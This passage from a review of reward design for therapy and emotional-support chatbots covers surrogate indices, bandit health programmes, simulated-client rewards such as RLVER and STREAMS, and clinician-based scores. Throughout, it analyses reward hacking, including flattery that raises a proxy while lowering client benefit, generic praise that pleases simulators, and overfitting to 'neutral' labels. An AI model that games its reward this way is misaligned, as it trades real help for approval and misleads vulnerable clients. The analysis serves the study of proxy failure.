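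The record in business is fairly good. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions based on the index after two weeks with decisions based on two-month results at Netflix. The two-month results supported 79% of the changes that the index favoured. The index identified 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported, so the company would need to run about 53% more two-week tests than two-month tests to find the same number. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to choose customer treatments that would increase revenue over 18 months. After the first month, its estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on realised revenue. A policy trained directly on the first months' revenue did not detectably beat the status quo.

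Both results come from older studies of revenue or use, which companies record almost without error. The studies also tested the index on a limited number of changes. Reinforcement learning makes thousands of small updates, each in whatever direction raises the score, so it is far more likely to raise the score through flaws in the index.

### How selection and training weaken a proxy

How much a proxy loses under this pressure depends on how the developer uses it. The mildest use is selection. An agent drafts 16 replies, a scorer rates them, and the client sees the one with the highest score. Suppose that the proxy score and the true benefit of replies are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. Measured in standard deviations from the average reply, the expected benefit of a reply with proxy score *p* is then

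expected benefit = 0.3 × *p*

The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen reply is therefore on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean on the benefit.

| Replies compared | Proxy score of the chosen reply | Its expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
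| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

In this model, selection always helps on average, but the benefit is less than a third of what one would expect from the scores. With 16 drafts, the chosen reply is still worse than an average one about 29% of the time. The danger is in assuming that the correlation stays at 0.3 among the highest scores. If those scores go mostly to flattering replies, choosing from 1,000 drafts could do more harm than choosing from four.

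Training goes further than selection because it changes which replies the agent produces in the first place. An invented model shows what can happen. An agent has some amount of skill and some amount of flattery, and

proxy = 0.5 × skill + 0.8 × flattery

outcome = 0.5 × skill − 0.3 × flattery

with the restriction that skill² + flattery² = 1. The restriction stands for limited room in a conversation, where more of one quality leaves less space for the other. Negative flattery means being more critical of the client than is customary.

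| Agent | Skill | Flattery | Proxy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the client | 0.86 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Pure skill | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A little flattery | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| More flattery | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Best on the proxy | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Moving from pure skill to the proxy's optimum raises the proxy score from 0.50 to 0.94 and cuts the outcome from 0.50 to 0.01. On a chart of the reward, this would look like a successful training run. The agent that is best for clients has a proxy score of 0.02, so a developer who ranked agents by the proxy would probably reject it.

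The agent's starting point also matters. A blunt and rather unskilled agent, with skill of 0.44 and flattery of −0.90, starts with a proxy score of −0.50 and an outcome of 0.49. Training improves both until the outcome peaks at 0.58, then lowers the outcome while the proxy continues to rise. A developer who validated the proxy before the peak would have good evidence for it, but would be wrong to rely on it for the rest of training.

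A high correlation in the records doesn't offer much protection either. Suppose the developer checked the proxy on human therapists, whose skill varies a good deal but who seldom flatter. If the standard deviation is 1 for skill and 0.3 for flattery, and the two are unrelated, proxy and outcome correlate at 0.81. Training on that proxy still ends at 0.01, because the therapists' records contain too little flattery to show much about its effect.

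The coefficients are made up, and different ones would give a milder or harsher result. Even if flattery did no harm, the outcome at the proxy's optimum would still fall from 0.50 to 0.27, because flattery takes the place of skill. The model shows that a proxy can pass a correlation test and still be nearly useless as a training target, and that the developer needs to know how the proxy behaves for agents unlike those in the existing data.

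### Health programmes that learned from daily measurements

Before language models could hold open-ended conversations, several health programmes used reinforcement learning with people's own short-term measurements as the reward. Most relied on *bandit* algorithms, which choose repeatedly among a few options and learn which yields the highest reward. A simple bandit treats each choice as having its own reward and does not plan ahead. These programmes learned from real people, which few therapy chatbots have done in published studies.

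In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) planned such a programme for American veterans with chronic back pain. Standard cognitive behavioural therapy for pain takes ten weekly hour-long sessions with a therapist, but some patients improve after one or two. Each week the algorithm chose between an hour-long call with a therapist, a 15-minute call and an automated telephone session. The reward was the patient's pedometer step count, reported daily by phone. The algorithm also took account of how much patients practised their skills and how well they were functioning, and it learned from both the patient's own record and those of similar patients. Simulations run beforehand led the team to estimate that the programme would achieve 93% of the usual gain in activity with 44% of the therapist time.

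The results, published in 2022, covered 278 patients. The adaptive programme was no worse than ten standard telephone sessions on pain-related disability, the main outcome, within a margin set in advance, and it used less than half the therapist time. At six months, significantly more of its patients had clinically meaningful improvements in physical function and pain intensity.

This is the best result of its kind, partly because the algorithm was rewarded for steps but the researchers judged the programme by measuring disability. The trial does not show that the learning was responsible, because it compared the adaptive programme with full-length therapy and not with a fixed rule. Moving everyone to shorter calls after the third week, for example, might have saved as much time without an algorithm.

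*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021–2022 trial of StayWell, a 60-day text-messaging programme for depression and anxiety. Each day, a learning algorithm chose one of six kinds of advice, such as tips on tolerating distress or on enjoyable activities, or no advice, and one of three times of day. Three hours after the tip, participants received a text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9, and that rating was the reward. A second group got the same kinds of message at random, so comparing the two groups isolated the effect of the learning. A third group got only the mood question.

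The analysis covered 1,121 adults, of whom 949 completed the final questionnaire. On the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its last item, the average score fell by 3.1 points with the algorithm, 2.5 with random messages and 2.7 with the mood question alone. These differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23), and the differences in anxiety were just short of significance (*p* = 0.053). Among people who began with mild symptoms, the algorithm's group improved by 1.2 points more than the group with random messages. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues examined this subgroup only after finding no significant differences in the main analysis, so this result still needs to be tested in another trial.

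The algorithm may have made so little difference because it learned only from each person's own ratings, and there were few of them. In 60 days, each participant received about eight messages of each kind. Participants in this group answered 74% of the mood questions, which leaves about six ratings per kind. If someone's daily mood varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of six ratings has a standard error of about 0.9 points. One text message is unlikely to change mood by nearly that much. The researchers suggest pooling data across participants.

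Mood three hours later may also have been the wrong target, since a tip that cheers someone up for an afternoon might not necessarily reduce their depression two months later. The trial cannot separate the two explanations because its stated outcomes were symptoms, response rates and dropout, which don't show whether the algorithm raised mood ratings as intended.

### Charging for later harm

Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, shows how a simple learning algorithm can partly account for the future. Twice a day for 70 days, an hour before the person's usual brushing time, the algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. A prompt may help that day, but people who get too many start to ignore them. A bandit rewarded only for the next brushing would keep sending them.

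Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore subtract a charge from the reward:

reward = brushing quality − cost of prompting

Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, less the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cap means that the algorithm gains nothing from making people brush for ten minutes. The cost is zero if the algorithm sends no prompt. If it does send one, the cost has two parts:

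- 100 points if the person has recently been brushing well (an average above 111) and has received prompts at more than about half of recent decision times
- a further 100 points if she has received prompts at more than about 80% of them, however well she brushes

Suppose a person who usually brushes well scores 120 after a prompt. The reward is 120 if she had received few prompts recently, 20 if she had received them at 60% of recent decision times, and −80 if she had received them at 90%. Unlike the extra rewards described earlier, which telescope and leave the best policy unchanged, the penalty for frequent prompts is meant to change what a short-sighted learner does. It stands in for the future brushing that another prompt would put at risk.

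In simulations, the version with no cost did worst in every setting, even when Trella and colleagues judged all versions on brushing alone. That supports the idea less than it seems to, because the designers built the same theory of annoyance into both the reward and the test, making the simulated people lose interest at exactly the thresholds that trigger the cost. They had little other evidence to use, since the simulation drew on 13 people who had never received a prompt.

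The toothbrush could record whether someone had brushed all four areas of the mouth, but this recording worked in only about 82% of sessions, so the designers left coverage out of the reward. Someone who brushes only their front teeth for two minutes therefore earns the same reward as someone who brushes all their teeth in that time.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe the version that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, and a data-saving fault left 72 usable records. The system used one statistical model for all participants and updated it every Sunday. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the reward in the same form, including the cost. *Effective Monitoring of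 Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) records that everyone in the trial had the algorithm, so the trial shows that such a system can run unattended for ten months but not that it improves brushing. The researchers planned a randomised second phase for 2025.

### Why a toothbrush is easier than a conversation

| Programme | What the algorithm chose | Reward | People | Finding |
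|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain therapy | One of three session types each week | Daily steps | 278 | No worse than standard therapy, in under half the therapist time |
| StayWell | Six kinds of tip or none, at one of three times | Daily mood, 1 to 9 | 1,121 | No significant difference from random messages |
| Oralytics | A prompt or none, twice a day | Brushing quality minus a cost | 79 | Ran as designed, with no control group |

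Oralytics gathered 72 × 140 = 10,080 usable decisions. If half were prompts, it had about 5,000 examples each of prompting and not prompting. An agent that sent 240 replies to each of the same 72 people would produce 17,280 replies, almost all of them different. It would also face the grouping problem described earlier, which hardly arises for a toothbrushing prompt.

Learning is difficult even with so few choices. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that prompts have small effects and influence behaviour less than work, stress and company do. The Oralytics team used a bandit because they did not expect 140 noisy decisions per person to support a method that plans ahead. Bandits also assume that rewards stay stable over time. In *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed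 bandits*, Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025) observe that this assumption typically fails in programmes meant to change behaviour, because people change.

Frequent measurement also helps because it gives each decision its own result. The brushing session comes about an hour after the prompt, and the next decision half a day later. In a course of therapy, one questionnaire has to serve as the result for hundreds of replies.

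A short list of actions also leaves less room for reward hacking. An algorithm that can only send or withhold a prompt, or choose between a long and a short call, cannot use persuasion or flattery to raise a brushing score or step count. StayWell is less secure because a message might lift the mood rating directly, but people wrote and reviewed all the messages beforehand. An agent that composes its own replies can discover any sentence that raises the score, including ones its designers never thought of.

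Developers of dialogue agents could borrow part of this design. A bandit could decide how often to check in, which exercise to offer next or when to suggest a human therapist, while a language model with fixed settings writes the messages. The system would then learn only the decisions that measurements can support, so it would not learn to write better replies.

### Learning before the final result arrives

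The programmes above replaced the late outcome with an early one. A developer can instead keep the late outcome as the target and treat early results as evidence about it. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that does this, and a longer paper of the same name (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) extended it. The problem came from the audio service Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that listeners would return to over 60 days. A new show must be out for two months before anyone can observe this outcome.

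The method uses old shows with complete 60-day records to estimate how listening on each day relates to listening on the others. It starts a new show's forecast at the average of past shows, with a wide margin of uncertainty, and revises it every day as listeners return or fail to. To choose a show, the algorithm draws one plausible value from each show's current forecast and recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain forecasts therefore get some chances, and poor ones are recommended less over time. This way of choosing, called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933.

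To apply this to therapy, suppose past versions of an agent produced an average improvement of 4 points at six months, with a standard deviation of 1 point between versions. Suppose also that the versions' two-week and six-month averages had a correlation of 0.6. If a new version's two-week result is one standard deviation above average, its six-month forecast rises to 4.6, not 5, and the forecast's standard deviation falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Six-month results can override this forecast as they arrive, a correction that a surrogate index used alone lacks.

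Zhang and colleagues prove that early results lower an upper limit on the expected loss from choosing worse options. They define the *value of progressive feedback*, *I*, as the information that incomplete records give about an option's true long-term average, beyond what complete records already give. It is a form of the mutual information described earlier for credit assignment. The limit is proportional to e^(−*I*), apart from a small rounding term. Before any complete results exist, and if all the variables are normally distributed, e^(−*I*) equals √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the true average and the best early prediction of it.

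| Correlation ρ | Factor | Reduction in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 56% |

Weak early signals are therefore of very little use. The correlation that matters here is also between versions of the agent, whereas researchers usually report the correlation between clients. Clients who feel better at two weeks may well be the ones who are better at six months, even if the versions that do best at two weeks don't do best later. With the arrhythmia drugs, for example, extra heartbeats predicted which patients would die but not which treatment would kill more of them.

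In tests on records of 200 podcasts, an algorithm that learned only from whether listeners came back on the second day kept making poor choices throughout. One that waited for full results did about as badly for the first 60 days and then improved. The impatient bandit did only slightly worse than a hypothetical algorithm that saw all 60 days of results immediately. When a new show replaced an old one every day, waiting for full results no longer helped, and the impatient bandit's total loss was less than half that of either of the other two learning methods. A company that revises its therapy agent every few weeks is in a similar position, because it replaces each version before that version's six-month results arrive.

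Spotify then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. Both groups received recommendations aimed at 60-day listening, but only one group's system used incomplete records. For recently released shows, that system increased 60-day listening time per recommendation seen by more than 50%. Across all shows, the increase was over 10%, though slightly fewer people tried a new show. The live system ranked shows by their forecasts and did not deliberately explore, so the test supports the forecasting more than the full algorithm.

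Podcasts are a favourable case. The target is the number of days on which someone listened, so the first ten days are part of the total they help to predict, whereas a client's mood in the second week is not part of her health at six months. The method also depends heavily on past data. It did no better than waiting when it began with an uninformative starting belief instead of one learned from old shows. Spotify learned its starting belief from another 200 shows, and half the shows in its data had at least 5,800 listener records. A therapy company would need many past versions of its agent, each with months of follow-up on many clients.

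The proof also assumes that new shows are random draws from the same population as the old ones, which is reasonable for a service that recommends shows other people have made. It is no longer reasonable once the early forecast becomes the reward, because training then produces versions of the agent selected for good forecasts, and the old relation between early and late results may not hold for them. It is safer to use such forecasts to choose which of several finished versions more clients should talk to, and to keep the early measurements out of training.

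## Simulated clients as the source of reward

Like MICA and EIBench, developers can train on simulated clients instead of waiting for real clients' results. Reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards (*RLVER*; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from Tencent, uses the simulated client's last reported mood as the reward for the whole conversation.

### From a persona to a reward

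RLVER takes its simulated client from a testing tool that largely the same Tencent team built and described in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The tool gives a language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, a persona (age, job, hobbies and way of speaking), a background story about some recent trouble, a goal for the conversation, and a hidden intention that the character must not reveal. The background story also sets out in advance which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood.

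After each reply from the agent, the model works through a fixed list of questions. What was the reply trying to convey? Does it fit the character's goal and hidden intention? What would the character think and feel about it? The model ends with a number between −10 and 10 and adds it to an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100. A second prompt then produces the character's next message in a tone that suits the new score. At 100 the character thanks the agent and says goodbye, and at a very low score the character walks out. If *e*_T is the emotion score at the end, the reward is

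*R* = *e*_T / 100

Suppose a character starts at 50 and four replies change the score by +8, −3, +10 and +6. The final score is 71, so the conversation earns 0.71. (The paper also mentions using the current score as a reward at every turn, which would reward small talk, but its account of the experiments gives the final score as the reward for the whole dialogue.)

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. They limited each conversation to 10 turns, though an appendix gives the limit as 8. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Some versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply. They counted a conversation as a success if it ended with the score at its maximum and as a failure if it ended with the score below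 10.

| Model | Support score | Successes | Failures | Casual chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no written reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

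The training improved scores on emotional support, the task it resembled, and lowered the best model's score on a mathematics test by only about a point. The improvement carried over only partly to casual chat (last column), where the same kind of simulator has everyday conversations instead of sharing troubles. The best model gained 24 points there, compared with 66 on emotional support. It finished 3 points behind Gemini on emotional support and 21 points behind on casual chat.

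### What "verifiable" means here

In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can compare the agent's answer with a known solution. Wang and colleagues call their reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in mood by set steps from the persona, the story and the conversation. Anyone can read those steps, which makes the score easier to inspect than the bare output of a reward model. A reader can check only that the simulator followed its instructions, because the character has no real mood to compare with the score. DeepSeek-V3 also played the characters in both training and testing, so the improvement from 13.3 to 79.2 measures how well the agent learned to please upset characters as that one model plays them.

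The Tencent researchers argue that varied characters make the score more trustworthy because they make reward hacking harder, since a trick that pleases one may annoy another. The score also correlates at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how understood and respected a client feels, and at 0.79 with ratings of empathy in the dialogue. These correlations show that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself, not that the score matches people's judgments, because the model filled in the inventory from inner thoughts it had written for the character and also gave the empathy ratings.

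Two other checks provide stronger evidence. When Zhang and colleagues had four different models play the characters, the rankings of ten agents correlated at 0.84 or more, so the rankings depend little on which model is used. Four people also read 100 conversations with the same information as the simulator, and agreed with it 85% of the time on whether the character's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with each other 79% of the time, which makes the simulator about as good as another reader. Both checks give only limited support for using the score as a training signal. The ten agents had not trained on the score, and a ranking that holds for them may fail for an agent that has. The readers' judgments of how a described character should react were also not compared with clients' reports of their own reactions.

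During training, the agents used praise and what the researchers call "deep empathy" much more often, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. Yet in more than a third of the training scenarios, the character secretly wants analysis or practical advice. The researchers acknowledge that the standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when it misses the character's goal, so praise may have earned reward whatever the character wanted. Their category of deep empathy also includes agreeing with the client by claiming to feel the same, and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a language model has to invent.

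In about an eighth of the scenarios, the character believes he did nothing wrong and wants the agent to agree. The simulator scores the agent on whether it satisfies this wish, regardless of whether the character was to blame. Other simulated ratings have favoured outright harmful replies, which is a problem with using approval as a reward.

RLVER's designers were not trying to build a therapist, so it should not be judged as one. The training prompt tells the agent that it is chatting with a friend and that its goal is to "improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their scenarios concern support from friends and family rather than professional counselling. The instructions define the emotion score as how much the character enjoys and engages in the conversation. A therapist treating a man who is afraid of buses would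 at some point suggest that he ride one, and he would probably enjoy the conversation less as a result. A developer who used this reward to train a therapy agent would therefore be training it not to make that suggestion.

### How simulated clients differ from real ones

A simulated client can be unrealistic in what it says or, in systems like RLVER, in how it scores what it hears.

The usual complaint about simulated clients is that they give in too easily. *PatientAct* (2026), which presents a new simulator, summarises earlier work as finding that simulated clients disclose too readily, accept a therapist's reinterpretation of their problems without resistance, and resolve their core issues in a single session. Student and professional counsellors who practised on the simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) found them generally realistic but mostly motivated and ready to change,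 and asked for more resistance and ambivalence. RLVER's scale has the same bias towards quick recovery, since a character who starts at 50 can be fully satisfied after five good replies.

Telling a simulated client to resist creates a different problem, because the resistance can be unrealistic. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomised study with more than 90 novice counsellors, the simulated patients had instructions to resist advice. Some participants valued the practice, but one felt the patient was "in a loop" of polite refusal and remarked that most real people just lie. A client who says she will do an exercise and then does not is probably harder for an agent to learn from than one who refuses, because the failure appears only at the next session.

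A simulated client's behavior also depends on which model plays it. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024) had several models play clients from the same kind of profile. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral tended to make them more resilient than the original clients, while Claude 3 and Llama 3 tended to make them more sensitive. Some simulated clients also showed vague symptoms, such as feeling nervous, that were not in their profiles. These models are old now, but the result gives some reason to doubt the claim that varied personas prevent reward hacking, because five hundred characters played by one model can share that model's tendencies, and an agent can learn to exploit them.

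Most of this evidence consists of counsellors' impressions or comparisons with a written profile. The studies that compare simulators with real people come from outside therapy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, carried out with an AI agent. People gave mixed judgements across eight aspects of quality, whereas simulated users were uniformly more positive. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and found that they fell far short of covering the range of real users' behaviour. Someone describing an assault has more reason to hold back than someone rebooking a flight, so the gap could well be wider in therapy, but these studies don't show how wide.

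### Training against clients who resist

The obvious fix is to make the simulated client harder to please. Wang and colleagues tried a strict client that never revealed its hidden intention and rewarded only replies that met it. The standard client's mood rose after 52% of a set of sample replies, while the strict client's rose after 33% of the same replies.

| Trained with PPO on | Written reasoning | Score with standard client | Score with strict client |
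|---|---|---|---|
| Standard client | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Strict client | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard client | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Strict client | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Agents trained on the strict client did worse than those trained on easier clients, even when tested with the strict client. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak agent seldom succeeded with the strict client and so had little to learn from, which is a sparse reward problem. Easier clients give an agent more successes to learn from, but some of those successes come from generic encouragement.

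*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "counselor-following" problem, in which simulated clients object for a few turns and then go along with whatever the counsellor says, which looks like progress. The paper's simulator, CARS, is designed to give clients a reason to resist. It bases each client on a diagram that cognitive behavioural therapists use to link a person's history and beliefs with her thoughts, feelings and actions. Before the client answers, the model identifies the topic and checks whether it touches one of her sensitive beliefs and, if so, whether the counsellor has just confirmed that belief. For example, a client may think that people in authority always find fault with her. If the counsellor scolds her for skipping her homework, he confirms the belief and she becomes defensive. If he asks what got in the way, he contradicts it, and her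 answer depends on her mood and the style she prefers.

Four experts in cognitive behavioural therapy rated the resistance of such clients from 1 to 5 for being well timed and consistent with its type, and the average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 depending on the underlying model. As in the Tencent study, the experts judged transcripts and had no real clients for comparison. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that CARS may miss passive withdrawal and people whose thinking does not fit the cognitive model.

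The counsellor trained on CARS, called STREAMS, has two parts. A small model chooses one of 15 strategies, such as clarifying, confronting or bringing the client back to the subject, and a larger one writes the reply. After both have learned from 2,000 synthetic dialogues, reinforcement learning trains the first on this reward, which builds on RLVER's:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The client's mood rises | Up to +1, in proportion |
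| The client's mood falls | Down to −1, in proportion |
| The session moves to its next stage | +0.5 |
| The session moves to its next stage while mood is above 70 | +2.5 |
| Each step away from the current stage | −0.1 |

Rewarding progress through the session gives the agent a reason to do more than cheer the client up, and the penalty for digressions is small enough to let it deal with an objection. The reward of 2.5 for moving on when the client's mood is above 70 is less well judged. An agent whose client is at 75 can move on and receive the full 2.5. If it first raises a painful subject and her mood drops to 60, it receives only 0.5 for moving on, minus the penalty for the drop. The agent therefore does best by getting the mood above 70 early and keeping it there, which is close to the superficial comfort the framework was meant to discourage. A separate emotion classifier checks the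 simulator's scores, but the incentive remains even when every score is accurate. Qin and colleagues do not report whether STREAMS learned to exploit it.

Reinforcement learning modestly reduced open resistance. With resistant clients, the share of client turns that showed it fell from 28% to 23% when the team's own model wrote the replies, and from 21% to 19% when GPT-5.4 wrote them. Four licensed practitioners then read 30 dialogues from each of six systems. They gave the best ratings to the version with reinforcement learning and GPT-5.4: 4.31 out of 5 for handling resistance, 4.28 for staying on the subject and 4.05 for progress. The reinforcement-learning version that used the team's own model scored nearly as well on the first two but only 3.51 on progress, which the researchers attribute to rigid use of the chosen strategies.

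Qin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that AI judges overrate general-purpose models because these models avoid resistance instead of working through it. Their evidence is thin. The practitioners did not rate any general-purpose model acting as counsellor on its own, and among the six systems they did rate, the AI judge ranked the same system first as they did on four of its five measures of the counsellor. Clients resisted GPT-5.4 in 26% of turns and the reinforcement-learning version of STREAMS in 23%, yet Qin and colleagues call the first figure low and treat it as a sign of avoidance, while calling the second moderate. They base this distinction on the strategies each system used, mainly GPT-5.4's preference for explaining and asking questions. That preference may be evasion or a reasonable way to calm someone down. Telling which would require data on the client's later progress,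 which a simulated client cannot provide.

*Beyond Compliance* (2026) trained a client model to resist for psychologically coherent reasons. It found that both general and specialised counselling models provoked resistance in 39% to 52% of turns, and that most then drifted off the subject and made little progress. A simulator like this is perhaps more useful as a test than as a reward, because it can show a developer that an agent handles conflict badly without training the agent to satisfy the simulator.

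### Whether the gain survives a change of client

Training an agent on one simulator and testing it on another shows how much of its improvement depends on the first. EIBench's agent kept about 90% of its gain when another company's model played the user. RLVER allows a partial test, because its best agent trained only with the standard client and scored 59.6 with the strict one. RLVER reports no score for the untrained model with the strict client. If that score were between 0 and 13.3, the untrained model's score with the standard client, the agent kept between 70% and 90% of its gain. But the same team built both clients on DeepSeek-V3, so the change of simulator is mild.

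*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) studied general-purpose assistants and also tested them with people. The study trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they talked to. For one copy, an ordinary language model was instructed to play the user. For another, the user was played by a model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. AI judges supplied the reward in both cases, so the simulated user provided only the conversation. The first three rows of the table give the judges' scores out of 100, and the last gives how often people preferred each trained assistant's replies to the untrained one's.

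| Tested with | Untrained | Trained on role-played users | Trained on fine-tuned users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played users | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned users from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| 283 people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained on role-played users gained 20 points with those users and 12 points, or 60% as much, with the fine-tuned users. The 60% is only a rough guide, because Suh and colleagues warn against comparing scores across rows, as judges give higher scores when users are cooperative. People preferred the trained assistant 50.6% of the time (confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), which is indistinguishable from chance. An improvement that carries over to a second simulator may therefore not carry over to people, which is a reason for caution about EIBench's 90%.

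On a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with plain role-played users beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Giving each simulated user a personality raised this to 61%, while fine-tuning the user simulator on real messages raised it to 68%. Using a stronger model for the role-play brought no significant gain, but fine-tuning a larger model raised the win rate to 75%. Therapy developers therefore can't count on newer language models to simulate clients realistically without data from real ones.

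Participants in Suh and colleagues' study were writing blog posts, stories and personal statements, and they judged the replies, not their own state weeks later. Still, the benefit of realistic simulated users was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and it grew as conversations went on. It was not detectable in mathematics and coding, where an answer is right or wrong whoever asked for it. Therapy is open-ended and involves long conversations, so it looks more like the tasks where the simulator matters most.

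The published results for RLVER, EIBench and STREAMS do not include a test in which people in distress talk to the agent before and after its training. The closest test is in the psychiatric intake study, whose agent trained on simulated patients and then did better with psychiatrists who played patients. This is evidence that skills learned in simulation can carry over, but only for taking a history and making a diagnosis.

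The natural next step is to fine-tune a simulated client on real clients' messages, which companies that run therapy apps could use if their users consent. This would make the simulated client's messages more realistic, but it would improve its scoring of replies less, because a transcript records what a client typed and seldom how she felt about the reply, let alone whether it helped. To learn a score from real clients, a developer would also need their ratings or questionnaires, which are the measurements that the simulator was supposed to replace.

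## Scores from clinicians, reward models and AI judges

A developer without ratings from real clients can score replies by whether a good clinician would approve of them. Developers have rewarded agents for using a therapist's words, reasoning as a therapist might, seeming to build a bond with the client, and producing replies that experts prefer. Each reward helps clients only if the quality it measures improves their mental health.

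### Copying a therapist's words

The method that needs the fewest resources compares the agent's reply with what a therapist said at the same point. BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE-L, developed for summarization, measure how many words and phrases two texts share. Saha and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on a reward that combined these two scores with a sentiment score, according to *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang and Ive, 2025).

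The number of words an agent's reply shares with a therapist's is a poor measure of its quality. If the therapist said, "Do not stop taking your tablets before you see your doctor," and the agent repeated the sentence without "not", its advice would be dangerous, yet all ten of its words would appear in the therapist's sentence in the same order. A sensible reply, such as "What would you like to ask your doctor about the tablets?", shares only four words with the therapist's.

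Zhang and Ive therefore kept word overlap out of their own reward, though they used it to evaluate the model and to choose its sampling settings. They trained GPT-2 on dialogues from the television drama *In Treatment*, in which actors play therapists and patients, with the reward

*R* = 1.1 × fluency + 1.2 × emotion + 1.1 × relevance + 0.7 × empathy + 0.7 × sentiment

The model labels each reply with an emotion, and the emotion score depends on whether that label matches the therapist's label in the data. The relevance score measures how similar the reply is to the client's message. Other small models score empathy and sentiment.

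Two of these scores are easy to raise without helping anyone. Most of the therapists' labels are "neutral", so a model can match most of them by nearly always choosing "neutral". After reinforcement learning the labels matched 99.3% of the time, and Zhang and Ive acknowledge that the model had overfitted to neutral emotion. The relevance score favours replies that repeat the client's message. When a user wrote that her ex kept texting and she didn't know how to respond, the model sometimes answered, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Counsellors repeat a client's words on purpose, but the formula gives the same credit to repetition that serves no purpose.

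The replies hardly improved with reinforcement learning. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored them 1.66 out of 5 on average before it and 1.72 after, and their score for practical helpfulness rose from 1.48 to 1.49. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, which partly explains the low scores. But the judge still gave the replies low scores when the most heavily weighted part of the reward was almost perfect.

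### Matching a therapist's reasoning

*MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) rewards the reasoning behind a reply, because two therapists can understand a client in the same way but express it in different words. The system uses motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people who are unsure about changing a habit, such as drinking, to find their own reasons for change. At each turn, a model with 3 billion parameters writes down the client's beliefs, wants, intentions, feelings and level of trust in the counsellor, along with a suitable strategy. A larger model uses these notes to write the reply.

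The smaller model's reward is the sum of three scores:

*R* = format + alignment + reasonableness

Format is 1 if the notes contain all the required parts and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the fraction of six items (the five judgements about the client and the choice of strategy) that match a reference set of notes. A general reward model scores reasonableness from 0 to 1. If complete notes match the reference on four of the six items and score 0.6 for reasonableness, the reward is 1 + 0.67 + 0.6 = 2.27.

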